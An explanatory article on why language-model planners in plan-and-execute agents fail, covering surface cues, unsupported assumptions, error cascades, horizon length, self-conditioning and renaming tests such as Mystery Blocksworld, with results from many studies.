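# Why language-model planners fail: surface cues, unsupported assumptions and spreading errors in plan-and-execute agents

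## What a plan-and-execute agent does and where its plans go wrong

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent runs such a model in a loop with ordinary software. The model writes an action, such as a web search or a click on a link, and the software performs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. In a plan-and-execute agent, a model first writes a plan for the whole task. The part that writes the plan is called the planner, and the part that carries out its steps is called the executor. Both can be the same model with different instructions.

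Researchers have built plan-and-execute agents to navigate websites, book travel and answer questions over databases and documents. A wrong answer alone seldom shows whether the plan was bad or the executor made a mistake in carrying out a good one.

### From task to plan to action

*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee et al., 2025) describes a typical system for web tasks. A user asks it to follow the top contributor to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The planner writes two steps: go to the Contributors section, then identify the top contributor and follow them. The executor receives this plan and the text of the current web page, and turns the first step into a click on a particular link. It then continues from the new page.

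The planner could not name the contributor at the start because it had not seen the list. In the simpler version of the system, the plan never changes, and the executor has to work out whatever the plan left out. In the fuller version, the planner writes a new plan after every action, using the current page and the record of earlier plans and actions. Once the list of contributors is open, the planner puts the right name into the remaining step.

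Erdogan and colleagues tested both versions on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on websites that include a forum, a shop and a map service. The system used Llama-3.3-70B, which is well behind current models, as both planner and executor. It completed 43.63% of the tasks with a fixed plan and 53.94% with replanning, though some of that gain may come from the extra training examples the replanning planner had.

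### Why separate the plan from the action

The main alternative has no separate plan. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a model alternate between a thought, an action and an observation. In a thought, written as free text, the model can break down the question, note what it has found or change its mind. It then acts on something outside itself, and the observation is the result. For questions that needed facts from several Wikipedia articles, the actions were to search for an article, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer. A ReAct agent can therefore plan in its thoughts, but it chooses one action at a time and doesn't have to follow what it wrote earlier. When Yao and colleagues sorted a sample of failed runs by hand, they attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, which included repeating the same thought and action in a loop, and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful.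 The model was Google's PaLM-540B, which has long been superseded.

*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested an early and very simple form of writing a plan before solving a problem. A single instruction told GPT-3 to understand the problem, devise a plan and then carry it out, with no tools and no separate executor. On 100 school mathematics problems, GPT-3 left out a step in 12 when given the usual instruction to think step by step, and in 7 when given the fuller version of the planning instruction. It misunderstood 27 problems with either instruction.

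One reason to keep the plan separate is to use fewer tokens, the fragments of text by which providers measure and bill usage. An agent that decides step by step has to process the task, the tool descriptions and the whole history again before each action. *ReWOO* (2023) argued early on that planning without waiting for tool results saves tokens. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches directly on four more recent models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Gemini-3-Flash. Each model answered questions over databases and Wikipedia, either step by step or from a complete plan that it revised only after a tool call failed. Accuracy was similar overall, and the complete plan typically used a third to a half as many tokens.

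There were exceptions in both directions. Gemini-3-Flash scored 15 points lower when working step by step on one of the database sets, where it repeated an identical tool call on 29% of the questions. Qwen3-235B scored almost 10 points higher when working step by step on the Wikipedia questions. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined questions over stable data and acknowledge that an agent that has to explore may still do better working step by step.

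Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* that agents without an overall plan fall into trial and error on long tasks. They trained a separate planner, and executors that used it did better than earlier methods on three sets of long tasks.

A plan also gives people something to inspect before the agent spends any money. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this kind of oversight with 248 people and an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model. The six everyday tasks included a credit card payment and a flight booking, and three of the six plans had faults. People were right about whether to trust the faulty plans in only 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the task and how much they could intervene, compared with 75% to 97% for the sound plans. Most people seem to have trusted any plan that looked reasonable.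 Letting them edit the plans slightly lowered the average quality, from 3.8 out of 5 to between 3.6 and 3.7, largely because some people made correct plans worse.

Separating planning from execution leads to early commitment, because a plan written at the start fixes choices before anyone has checked their consequences or found the missing facts. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers, concludes that methods which commit early gain coherence but become fragile when something happens that the plan did not account for. Methods that delay choices handle surprises better but need more computation and sometimes lose coherence.

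The executor may also be unable to use the plan. *CoDA* (2025) attributes this to the habit of designing planners and executors separately. In one of He and colleagues' tasks, the planner put two currency transactions into a single step. The executor turned each step into exactly one action, so it dropped a transaction, and every run in which people could not edit the plan failed. Erdogan and colleagues found that a poor plan can be worse than none. Their best-trained executor completed 36.97% of tasks without a planner and 23.63% with a planner not trained on the websites. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports that merely adding a plan to a ReAct agent helped only slightly across three recent models. On simulated household tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 44% to 48%.

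Some recent systems mix the two designs. *C-World* (2026) describes one for agents with long tasks and many tools. The planner writes a graph of sub-goals before the actor starts, and the actor then pursues them as a ReAct agent would. After each step, the planner marks the current sub-goal as complete or pending and sends a correction if the actor has gone off track or got stuck.

### What makes a plan valid

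Automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, has an exact definition of a sound plan. In a simple example, a van and a parcel are at a depot, and the task is to get the parcel to a clinic. A state describes the situation at one moment, which here is the location of the van and the parcel. An action turns one state into another. Its preconditions are what must be true before the action can happen, and its effects are what it changes. The goal is a condition that the last state must meet, which here is that the parcel is at the clinic.

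| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Load the parcel | Van and parcel are in the same place | Parcel is in the van |
| Drive to the clinic | Van is at the depot | Van is at the clinic |
| Unload the parcel | Parcel is in the van | Parcel is where the van is |

A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when that action is carried out and the final state meets the goal. "Load, drive, unload" is valid. "Drive, load, unload" fails at the second action because the van is already at the clinic and the parcel is still at the depot. Every action in "Load, drive" can be carried out, but the plan is invalid because it leaves the parcel in the van.

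*A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) defines a planning problem in general terms as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, an initial state s₀ and a set of goal states G. T takes a state and an action and returns the next state, so sᵢ₊₁ = T(sᵢ, aᵢ). A solution is a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ that leads from s₀ to a state sₙ in G. Preconditions limit which actions are available in each state.

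The standard notation for such problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. In PDDL, the precondition for loading is `(and (at parcel depot) (at van depot))`. Because the notation makes everything explicit, a program called a validator can check a plan mechanically. It starts from the initial state, tests each action's preconditions, applies its effects, and compares the final state with the goal.

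A validator can check only what the description contains. If the clinic closes at noon and the PDDL file omits this, a plan to arrive at one o'clock will pass. Cao, Men and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models for Planning* that turning an ordinary request into such a description takes a lot of expert work, and that small errors in the description can make the whole plan fail. Most requests to an agent are plain sentences with no list of preconditions.

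### Planning before looking

Cao and colleagues distinguish two ways to choose a sequence of actions. In open-loop planning, the agent chooses all the actions from the initial state s₀ alone. In closed-loop planning, it chooses each action aᵢ after observing the states from s₀ up to sᵢ. ReAct is closed-loop. A plan that is never revised is open-loop, even if the executor sees each new web page while following it.

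The difference hardly matters for the van, because the planner knows the whole state and the effect of every action. But a website or an unread document is what Aghzal and colleagues call a partially observable setting, where the agent sees only part of the true state and has to form beliefs about the rest. Any detailed plan that a model writes before looking will therefore contain guesses.

The harm from a planner's guesses depends on when it can correct them. Otani and colleagues observe that when a planner revises its plan, it has the same record of actions and results as a step-by-step agent. The two differ in when they use that record. Erdogan and colleagues revise the plan after every action, which they admit can be slow. Otani and colleagues revise it only when a tool call fails or returns no valid result. This takes less computation, but a wrong result that looks normal does not trigger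 a revision.

### The lighthouse question

The following example is invented. An agent can reach a long story only through a keyword search, and it receives the question: how often did Mara visit the lighthouse before the fire? In the story she goes there twice, both times before the fire. One passage speaks of the lighthouse and the other of "the tower". Her brother visits the lighthouse twice. The story gives no dates. The planner, which has not read it, writes four steps:

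1. Find the passages that contain the word "lighthouse".
2. List the visits in those passages.
3. Find the date of the fire.
4. Count the visits before that date.

The search returns one visit by Mara and two by her brother, but misses Mara's visit to the tower. The executor lists these three visits, finds no date for the fire, treats all three as earlier than the fire, and counts them. The agent answers 3, but the correct answer is 2. Each step produces output the next can use, so none looks broken.

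The first error comes from a surface cue, a feature of the wording that suggests a step without establishing that the step is right. The question contains the word "lighthouse", so the plan searches for that word. But the question is about Mara's visits to the lighthouse, whatever the story calls it. Searching for the word misses one of her visits and includes two of her brother's, and no later step checks who made each visit.

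The plan also rests on an unsupported assumption, something that must be true for the plan to work but that neither the task nor any observation establishes. This plan assumes that the story gives dates. Step 4 has the precondition that the dates of the fire and each visit are known, which was false when the executor took the step. A validator would have stopped the run there if someone had written the precondition down. Instead, the executor guessed. The guess happened to be right about Mara, because both her visits came before the fire. If she had gone back to look at the ruins and the search had found that passage, the agent would have wrongly counted that visit too.

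Finally, the search error spread through the run. A root error is a fresh mistake, and an inherited error is one that follows from an earlier mistake. An error cascade is a sequence of inherited errors set off by one root error. Here, the choice of search term is a root error. The list of three visits and the final count are inherited errors, since the executor correctly listed and counted what it had received. Improving the counting step would therefore not correct the final count. The guess about the dates is a separate root error because it does not follow from the search.

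The final answer doesn't reliably show whether the plan had faults. If the brother had gone to the lighthouse only once, the same faulty plan would have produced 2, and a test that compared answers would have marked it correct.

Revising the plan would not necessarily have helped either. Under Otani and colleagues' rule, the search would not have triggered a revision, because it returned three passages. The missing date would have triggered one, but only if the executor had reported it instead of guessing. A planner that reconsidered its plan after every action might have noticed the brother's name, though nothing in the three passages points to the tower. A ReAct agent that began with the same search would have lacked the same evidence. Yao and colleagues found that their agent had trouble recovering even from searches whose results, unlike these passages, looked uninformative.

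## Testing whether the agent can carry out a correct plan

One way to tell a bad plan from a poor executor is to replace the agent's plan with a correct one and run the task again. If the agent still fails, improving the planner would not have been enough.

### Running the test and reading the result

The supplied plan has to be correct and complete. A validator can confirm this for a task described in PDDL, but for most other tasks somebody has to try the plan out. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) did this for 163 changes to real software projects. A coding agent followed each reference plan one step at a time, and another agent revised any step that didn't produce code equivalent to the developers' own. Two of the researchers then reviewed every plan. An incomplete plan can do harm. In *From Plan to Action* (2026), some coding agents did worse with a plan that was missing a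 phase than with no plan.

Only the content of the plan should change between the two runs, because a plan's format can also affect the result. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) compared plans written as subgoals, narratives, pseudocode and checklists, and found that the format significantly affected an agent's success on web tasks. In *Plan-and-Patch* (2026), writing one planner's plans as prose raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 44.0% to 61.9% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks.

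Each version also needs several runs. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-5-based agent attempt each desktop computer task in OSWorld ten times. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% every time. A single failure with one version and a single success with the next are therefore weak evidence that the change helped.

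The executor may also ignore the plan. Oota and colleagues compared ReAct agents' actions with their declared plans. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried out all its declared steps in order in only 27% of runs. It never did so for plans of eight or more steps, though there were few of these. When software forced the agent to follow the structure of its plan, success rose from 48% to 92%. Some of that gain may come from extra attempts, since the design that did best on ALFWorld tries several plans and keeps the best result.

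| With a correct plan, the agent | Most likely fault | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | The original plan | Whether the new plan contained facts the agent should have found for itself |
| follows the plan and fails | Execution or the environment | The same plan with a stronger executor |
| ignores the plan and fails | The link between planner and executor | Software that enforces the order of the steps |
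| ignores the plan and succeeds | Unclear | More runs with the original plan |

A failure with a correct plan does not clear the original plan, which may have been bad as well.

*Plan-and-Patch* compares two executors, Qwen3-8B and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5, on identical plans for the ALFWorld tasks. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 44% to 68% of the tasks, depending on the planner and the format, and Sonnet 5 succeeded on about 95%. Most of the plans that failed with Qwen3-8B were therefore usable, although a strong executor can also repair a faulty plan as it goes.

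If an agent with near-perfect knowledge of its environment still fails to carry out a correct plan, the cause may be the environment. In *LERa* (2025), such agents followed correct plans and succeeded every time in two simulated environments, but only about 75% of the time in a third, the household simulator ALFRED, partly because of bugs in the simulator.

In the lighthouse example, a correct plan would have the executor search for both "lighthouse" and "tower", keep only Mara's visits, use the order of events in the story to decide which came before the fire, and count them. If the agent now answers 2, the original plan was probably at fault. If it still counts the brother's visits despite the plan, the executor needs work. A success should be interpreted with care, because this plan includes the fact that the tower is the lighthouse, which the planner could not have known before reading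 the story.

### A task with no planning left in it

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) removed planning from a task by giving a model both the plan and the knowledge it needed. The knowledge was a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. The plan was a series of words, given one per turn, and the model had to add each word's value to a running total. If "alarm" was worth 88 and "coach" was worth −31, the correct answers were 88 and then 57.

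The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models went considerably longer without a mistake than smaller ones, although the smaller models had all the knowledge the task required.

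In further tests, the models were almost perfect when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they kept a running total of numbers given to them directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main problem is keeping track of the current state while doing something else. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a later study of the same Qwen3 models, suggests a partial remedy. A counter that the models wrote out explicitly stayed accurate, whereas Pai and Xian (2026) had found that an implicit count of rounds did not.

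Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn while getting at least 80% of the totals right. Without written reasoning, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six. Among reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These figures show how widely models can differ, but they don't measure current models, which have replaced all four.

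### From the accuracy of one step to the length of a task

A simple formula connects the accuracy of a single step with the length of task a model can manage. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets H steps in a row right with probability p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. The horizon length is the number of steps at which this probability has fallen to a chosen success rate s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore:

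H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, ln(s) is −0.693. At a step accuracy of 99%, ln(p) is −0.01005, so the horizon is 69 steps. At 99.9%, ln(p) is −0.0010005 and the horizon is 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point in step accuracy therefore makes the horizon about ten times as long, but it would hardly change the score on a benchmark of short questions.

By the same formula, GPT-5's single-turn length of 2,176 steps at an 80% success rate corresponds to one error in about 9,750 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's length of 432 corresponds to one in about 1,900. The two models would have looked almost identical if measured by step accuracy.

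(Horizon length in this sense counts steps. The better-known time horizon of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures whole tasks by how long they take people.)

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed and that earlier steps don't affect this likelihood. Sinha and colleagues use it only as an illustration because neither assumption holds in general. Some steps in real tasks are harder than others, and in their experiment, accuracy fell as the run went on. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have lasted 69 turns, but Qwen3-32B, which was almost perfect on the first turn, lasted fewer than 15. That corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per turn. Applying the formula to first-step accuracy can therefore greatly overestimate the horizon.

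The formula also assumes that the model never corrects a mistake, so that a single error ruins the task. This assumption suits a running total, where a wrong addition stays in the total unless a later error happens to cancel it. But an agent that clicks the wrong link on a website can often notice and go back, so the formula may underestimate its horizon.

### Why later steps go wrong more often

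Accuracy could have fallen during a run because the context, the text that the model reads before each answer, kept getting longer, or because the model's earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the context with artificial ones, made a chosen share of these wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right value to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the measure included only root errors and not inherited ones.

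When the record contained only correct answers, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length alone. The drop was smaller in larger models, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the record rose, even in these models. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

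They tentatively suggest that size did not help because larger models are better at what training teaches, which is predicting the most likely continuation of a text. After a long record of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation.

By contrast, the Qwen3 reasoning models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their further training rewarded correct results rather than likely text. Another is that the software removed the chains of thought from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their old answers when they reasoned about a new one. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect. The result for reasoning models comes from one model family and one kind of record, so it does not rule out contextual drag, in which a failed attempt makes a model more likely to make similar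 errors when it tries again.

For models without such training, showing only the most recent turns helped them stay accurate for more turns, because each new total depends only on the previous total and the next word. An agent that needs a detail from much earlier in its run would lose it. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals helped Gemma3 models at first but filled up their context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

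Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. But without rewriting the record, nobody can tell whether the earlier mistakes in those runs caused the later ones.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) started a debate about whether failures on long tasks come from planning or from execution. The researchers tested reasoning models on four puzzles, making each one progressively larger. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the model must move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

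Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini could solve small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks, or 255 moves. The models also wrote shorter chains of thought as the puzzles approached that size, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning has a basic limit.

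Sinha and colleagues think that the models failed in execution. They argue that the models must have known the right plan because they followed it correctly for many steps. One of Shojaee and colleagues' own experiments supports this reading for the Tower of Hanoi. They put the solution algorithm into the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. If the models had lacked only a plan, accuracy should have improved, but it did not. They got the same result with Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue pieces on a line have to swap sides. That evidence is weaker because the algorithm they supplied was a trial-and-error search, so the model still had to find the right moves.

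*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, argues that the test itself was flawed. Listing every move takes a lot of tokens, and in one replication a model broke off its answer with a note that this was to avoid making it too long. Some of the River Crossing puzzles also had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the test counted every such puzzle as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms that a boat for three can take at most five pairs across.

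Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs from a revised version, but they rejected the claim that output limits explained the failures. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came within the first 50 or so, long before the model could have run out of space. Lawsen estimates that 64,000 tokens leave room for 12 or 13 disks and concedes that the models collapsed with fewer, but suggests that they misjudged their remaining space and stopped too soon. That would explain an unfinished answer better than an early wrong move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a budget of 30,000 tokens. No answer was cut short, and the study concluded that token limits were not the main cause of failure.

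Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. In a small trial, they nearly always got it right. This fits the view that the models had the plan but failed to carry it out. It also suggests that people building agents could avoid such failures by letting ordinary software do the mechanical steps. Sinha and colleagues caution that reasoning is often too fuzzy to hand over to software.

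The failures on River Crossing with three pairs are harder to explain as execution errors. The puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, and a model that got 99% of steps right would complete all 11 about 90% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong at about the fourth. More probably, the models failed at planning, either because they could not find a valid plan or because they did not check their moves against the rule about agents. Execution errors still seem the best explanation for the Tower of Hanoi failures. Newer models have replaced all of those in the original test, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed don't show where current models would fail.

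### Giving real agents a reference plan

Outside puzzles, the benefit of a correct plan varies. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave three small models plans for 104 tasks on live websites. The plans had about three subgoals each and came from steps that experts had marked as essential. GPT-5-nano completed 36.4% of the tasks with these plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17.3%. GPT-5-nano did better with these plans than with plans it wrote itself in ordinary language, but only slightly better than with plans it wrote in PDDL.

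Most tasks therefore failed even with a good plan. About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of the addresses it tried to open directly did not work. Stronger models may well do better. GPT-5-nano also judged whether tasks succeeded, so the exact figures are less certain.

*Alpha* (2026) compared a language-model planner with a scripted one on robot manipulation tasks. Across 75 matched pairs of runs, the scripted planner succeeded in 64% and the language model in 44%. But the whole difference came from 15 pairs in which the experimenters deliberately corrupted the planner's output. In the other 60, both planners succeeded in the same 33 and failed in the same 27, so a better plan would not have helped.

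*OntoPlan* (2026) found the opposite. Its robot system completed 133 of 150 tasks when a conventional planning program worked out the plan from a PDDL description, and 47 without that plan. A language model wrote the conditions the plans had to meet, so the plans were not guaranteed to be correct, but none failed on a precondition. The remaining failures came mainly from misread instructions or wrongly identified objects.

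Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested plans that a model had written from an agent's earlier successes and failures. After two rounds, the plans raised GPT-5's success rate on OSWorld from 68.1% to 72.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 73.1% to 73.0%, after a dip in the first round that the researchers suspect came from incomplete feedback on its earlier runs. Nobody had checked that the plans were correct, so this is a weaker test of whether an agent can carry out a correct plan. Rewriting the instructions to make clear what counted as success raised GPT-5's rate more, from 57.6% to 68.1%. An agent that fails with a correct plan may therefore have been given an unclear task.

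Poor execution can also make a planner look worse than it is. *WorldGuide* (2026) describes a system that generates video of a task being carried out and plans each step from the video so far. Replacing its planner with reference actions raised task success by 5.49%. Giving the executor a memory, without changing the planner, raised the measured accuracy of the plans by 7.49%, because the planner had better video to work from.

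### When more than one plan is correct

Sinha and colleagues' task has only one correct plan, because adding up different words would almost always give a different total. Most real tasks have several, and an agent may fail with one but succeed with another. In the lighthouse example, a plan could search for both names of the building or for every passage that mentions Mara. Both can work, but the search for Mara may return far more text, and an executor that loses track of long passages may fail with it. Such a failure shows only that the agent could not carry out that particular plan, so it makes sense to try another correct plan before concluding that the executor is generally at fault.

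An agent may also depart from the supplied plan and still act correctly, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing each action with the plan would then count valid choices as mistakes. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) measured how closely two web agents followed one person's route. The agent that planned everything in advance matched 58% of the person's steps, and the one that chose each step as it went matched 82%. The lower figure could reflect worse planning or a different route to the same page.

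Zhou and colleagues deal with this by asking what each part of a plan has to achieve. The language model that judges their coding agents accepts different files, designs and orders of steps if they do the same job and respect the project's constraints. Its verdicts matched people's in 96% of a sample of 50.

A separate analysis looked at where each run first went wrong. Planning was the main fault in 5.5% to 17.8% of runs and coding in 7.4% to 37.4%, depending on the agent and the model. The models included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. For most combinations of agent and model, the most common fault was missing a requirement that the request did not state. Supplying a finished plan would hide this fault, because the plan's author would already have worked out the requirement.

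## Testing whether a planner follows the task or its wording

Once a run with a correct plan has shown that the planner is probably at fault, the next step is to find out why it wrote a bad plan. In the lighthouse example, the planner took the search term straight from the wording of the question. One way to test for this kind of fault is to reword a task without changing what it requires. A planner that works from the rules should do about as well as before, while one that relies on surface cues should do worse.

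### How a planner comes to depend on wording

Familiar names make it much easier for a language model to predict what comes next. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of picking up an object, which usually leads to holding it. Similarly, a model can write "load the parcel, drive to the clinic, unload the parcel" because those words often appear in that order. The plan is valid as long as the task follows the usual pattern, but if the van started at the clinic and the parcel at the depot, it would fail at its first action.

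Some tasks are familiar to models as a whole. Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks on a table, has been a standard exercise for decades. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) think modern models probably saw it in training (*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*). A model that did may remember how Blocksworld plans usually go.

The prompt can also add surface cues. It often includes a worked example, a sample task with its solution. If the new task closely resembles the sample, the model can produce a valid plan by copying the solution and changing the names. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati found in 2024 that the success of ReAct prompts depended mainly on how similar the worked examples were to the new task, and very little on the thoughts between the actions. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati found that year that chain-of-thought prompts for Blocksworld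 helped only when the examples closely matched the type of problem, and that the benefit faded as the stacks grew taller than the ones in the examples.

Both studies used models that are now long out of date, but the check they suggest is still easy to run. The tester takes the worked examples from a different kind of task and sees whether the plans get worse. In a large test described below, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, took the precaution of using worked examples from two domains outside the test. A domain is a set of rules, such as those of Blocksworld, that many tasks can share. One of the two, Logistics, is still fairly close to a domain in the test, because both involve delivering packages by vehicle.

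### The renaming test, step by step

The renaming test replaces every meaningful name in a task with an arbitrary string. A small Blocksworld task from Huang and colleagues shows how it works. A red block sits on a blue block, a yellow block stands next to them, and the goal is to have the blue block on the red one. The arm can hold one block at a time and lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. A planner that followed the wording of the goal might begin by picking up the blue block, but a valid plan has to move the red block off it first.

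To run the test:

1. List every action, object and kind of fact in the task, and give each one its own arbitrary string.
2. Make the same replacements everywhere, including in the rules, the starting state, the goal and any worked examples.
3. Solve the renamed task with a classical planner, a conventional program that searches for plans, to confirm that it still has a solution.
4. Give both versions to the same model with the same settings, preferably several times.
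5. Translate the model's plans back into the original names and check them with a validator.

| | Original | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `on(red, blue)`, `on-table(blue)`, `on-table(yellow)`, `clear(red)`, `clear(yellow)`, `arm-empty` | `k7q(t9, m3)`, `r9t(m3)`, `r9t(c6)`, `v2m(t9)`, `v2m(c6)`, `z4h` |
| Goal | `on(blue, red)` | `k7q(m3, t9)` |
| Preconditions of one action | `unstack(x, y)` needs `on(x, y)`, `clear(x)`, `arm-empty` | `f3x(x, y)` needs `k7q(x, y)`, `v2m(x)`, `z4h` |
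| Valid plan | `unstack(red, blue)`, `put-down(red)`, `pick-up(blue)`, `stack(blue, red)` | `f3x(t9, m3)`, `b6n(t9)`, `h1d(m3)`, `j5p(m3, t9)` |

The two versions have the same states, preconditions, effects and valid plans, so a classical planner solves one as easily as the other.

A test can also rename a task by degrees. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, with different shares of the action and fact names made meaningless. The model wrote valid plans for 67.5% of the tasks with the original names, 62.5% with a quarter of the names changed, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40% with all of them. With only 40 tasks, the small differences between neighbouring levels mean little, but the overall fall from 27 valid plans to 16 is substantial.

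Qwen never refused a task. The extra failures came from actions whose preconditions did not hold and from malformed actions. These are worth counting separately because a malformed action may be only an error in copying an unfamiliar string, while choosing an action whose preconditions do not hold is a planning error.

### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

The best-known renaming test is Mystery Blocksworld, part of the PlanBench set of planning tasks. It replaces the usual names with ordinary words that have nothing to do with blocks. Picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking one becomes "feast", and a block on top of another "craves" it. Another version uses random strings.

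Some early models could not solve a single renamed task, even though the original tasks were small, with at most five blocks and sixteen steps. Critics saw this as evidence that the models were matching familiar patterns and could not plan. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, which tested OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, described progress on PlanBench since GPT-3 as surprisingly slow.

Later scores are higher but vary widely between models. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how four models did on 600 Mystery Blocksworld tasks without a classical planner. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 solved none, GPT-5.2 solved 6.2% and Claude 4.6 solved 60.5%.

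The figure for GPT-5.2 is hard to reconcile with the results of Corrêa and colleagues, in which the older GPT-5 solved 42% of a much harder set of renamed tasks. Differences in the amount of reasoning, the prompt or the kind of replacement names might explain the discrepancy. In *On Planning Through LLMs*, Putelli, Rossetti and colleagues note that planning studies differ widely in the models they use, the information they supply and how they evaluate the results. A score on renamed tasks is therefore hard to interpret unless the same study also gives the score on the original tasks.

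### A larger test with new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues made that comparison on tasks far larger than PlanBench's. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. The domains included Blocksworld, carrying passengers by elevator, pushing boxes with a robot, and operating a group of planetary rovers. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and some tasks needed plans of several hundred steps or more.

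Each model received a PDDL description of each task and had one attempt to solve it, without tools. A validator checked every plan. For comparison, three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task. The best of them, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 of the 360 tasks. Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all the names of actions, facts and objects with random strings and repeated the test.

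| Model | Solved with original names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |

With the original names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best classical planner, and with random strings it solved almost as many. GPT-4.1, which had no training for long reasoning, solved no tasks without the names. A higher overall score doesn't always mean that a model depends less on names, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved fewer tasks than GPT-5 on both versions but lost a smaller share of its solutions when random strings replaced the names.

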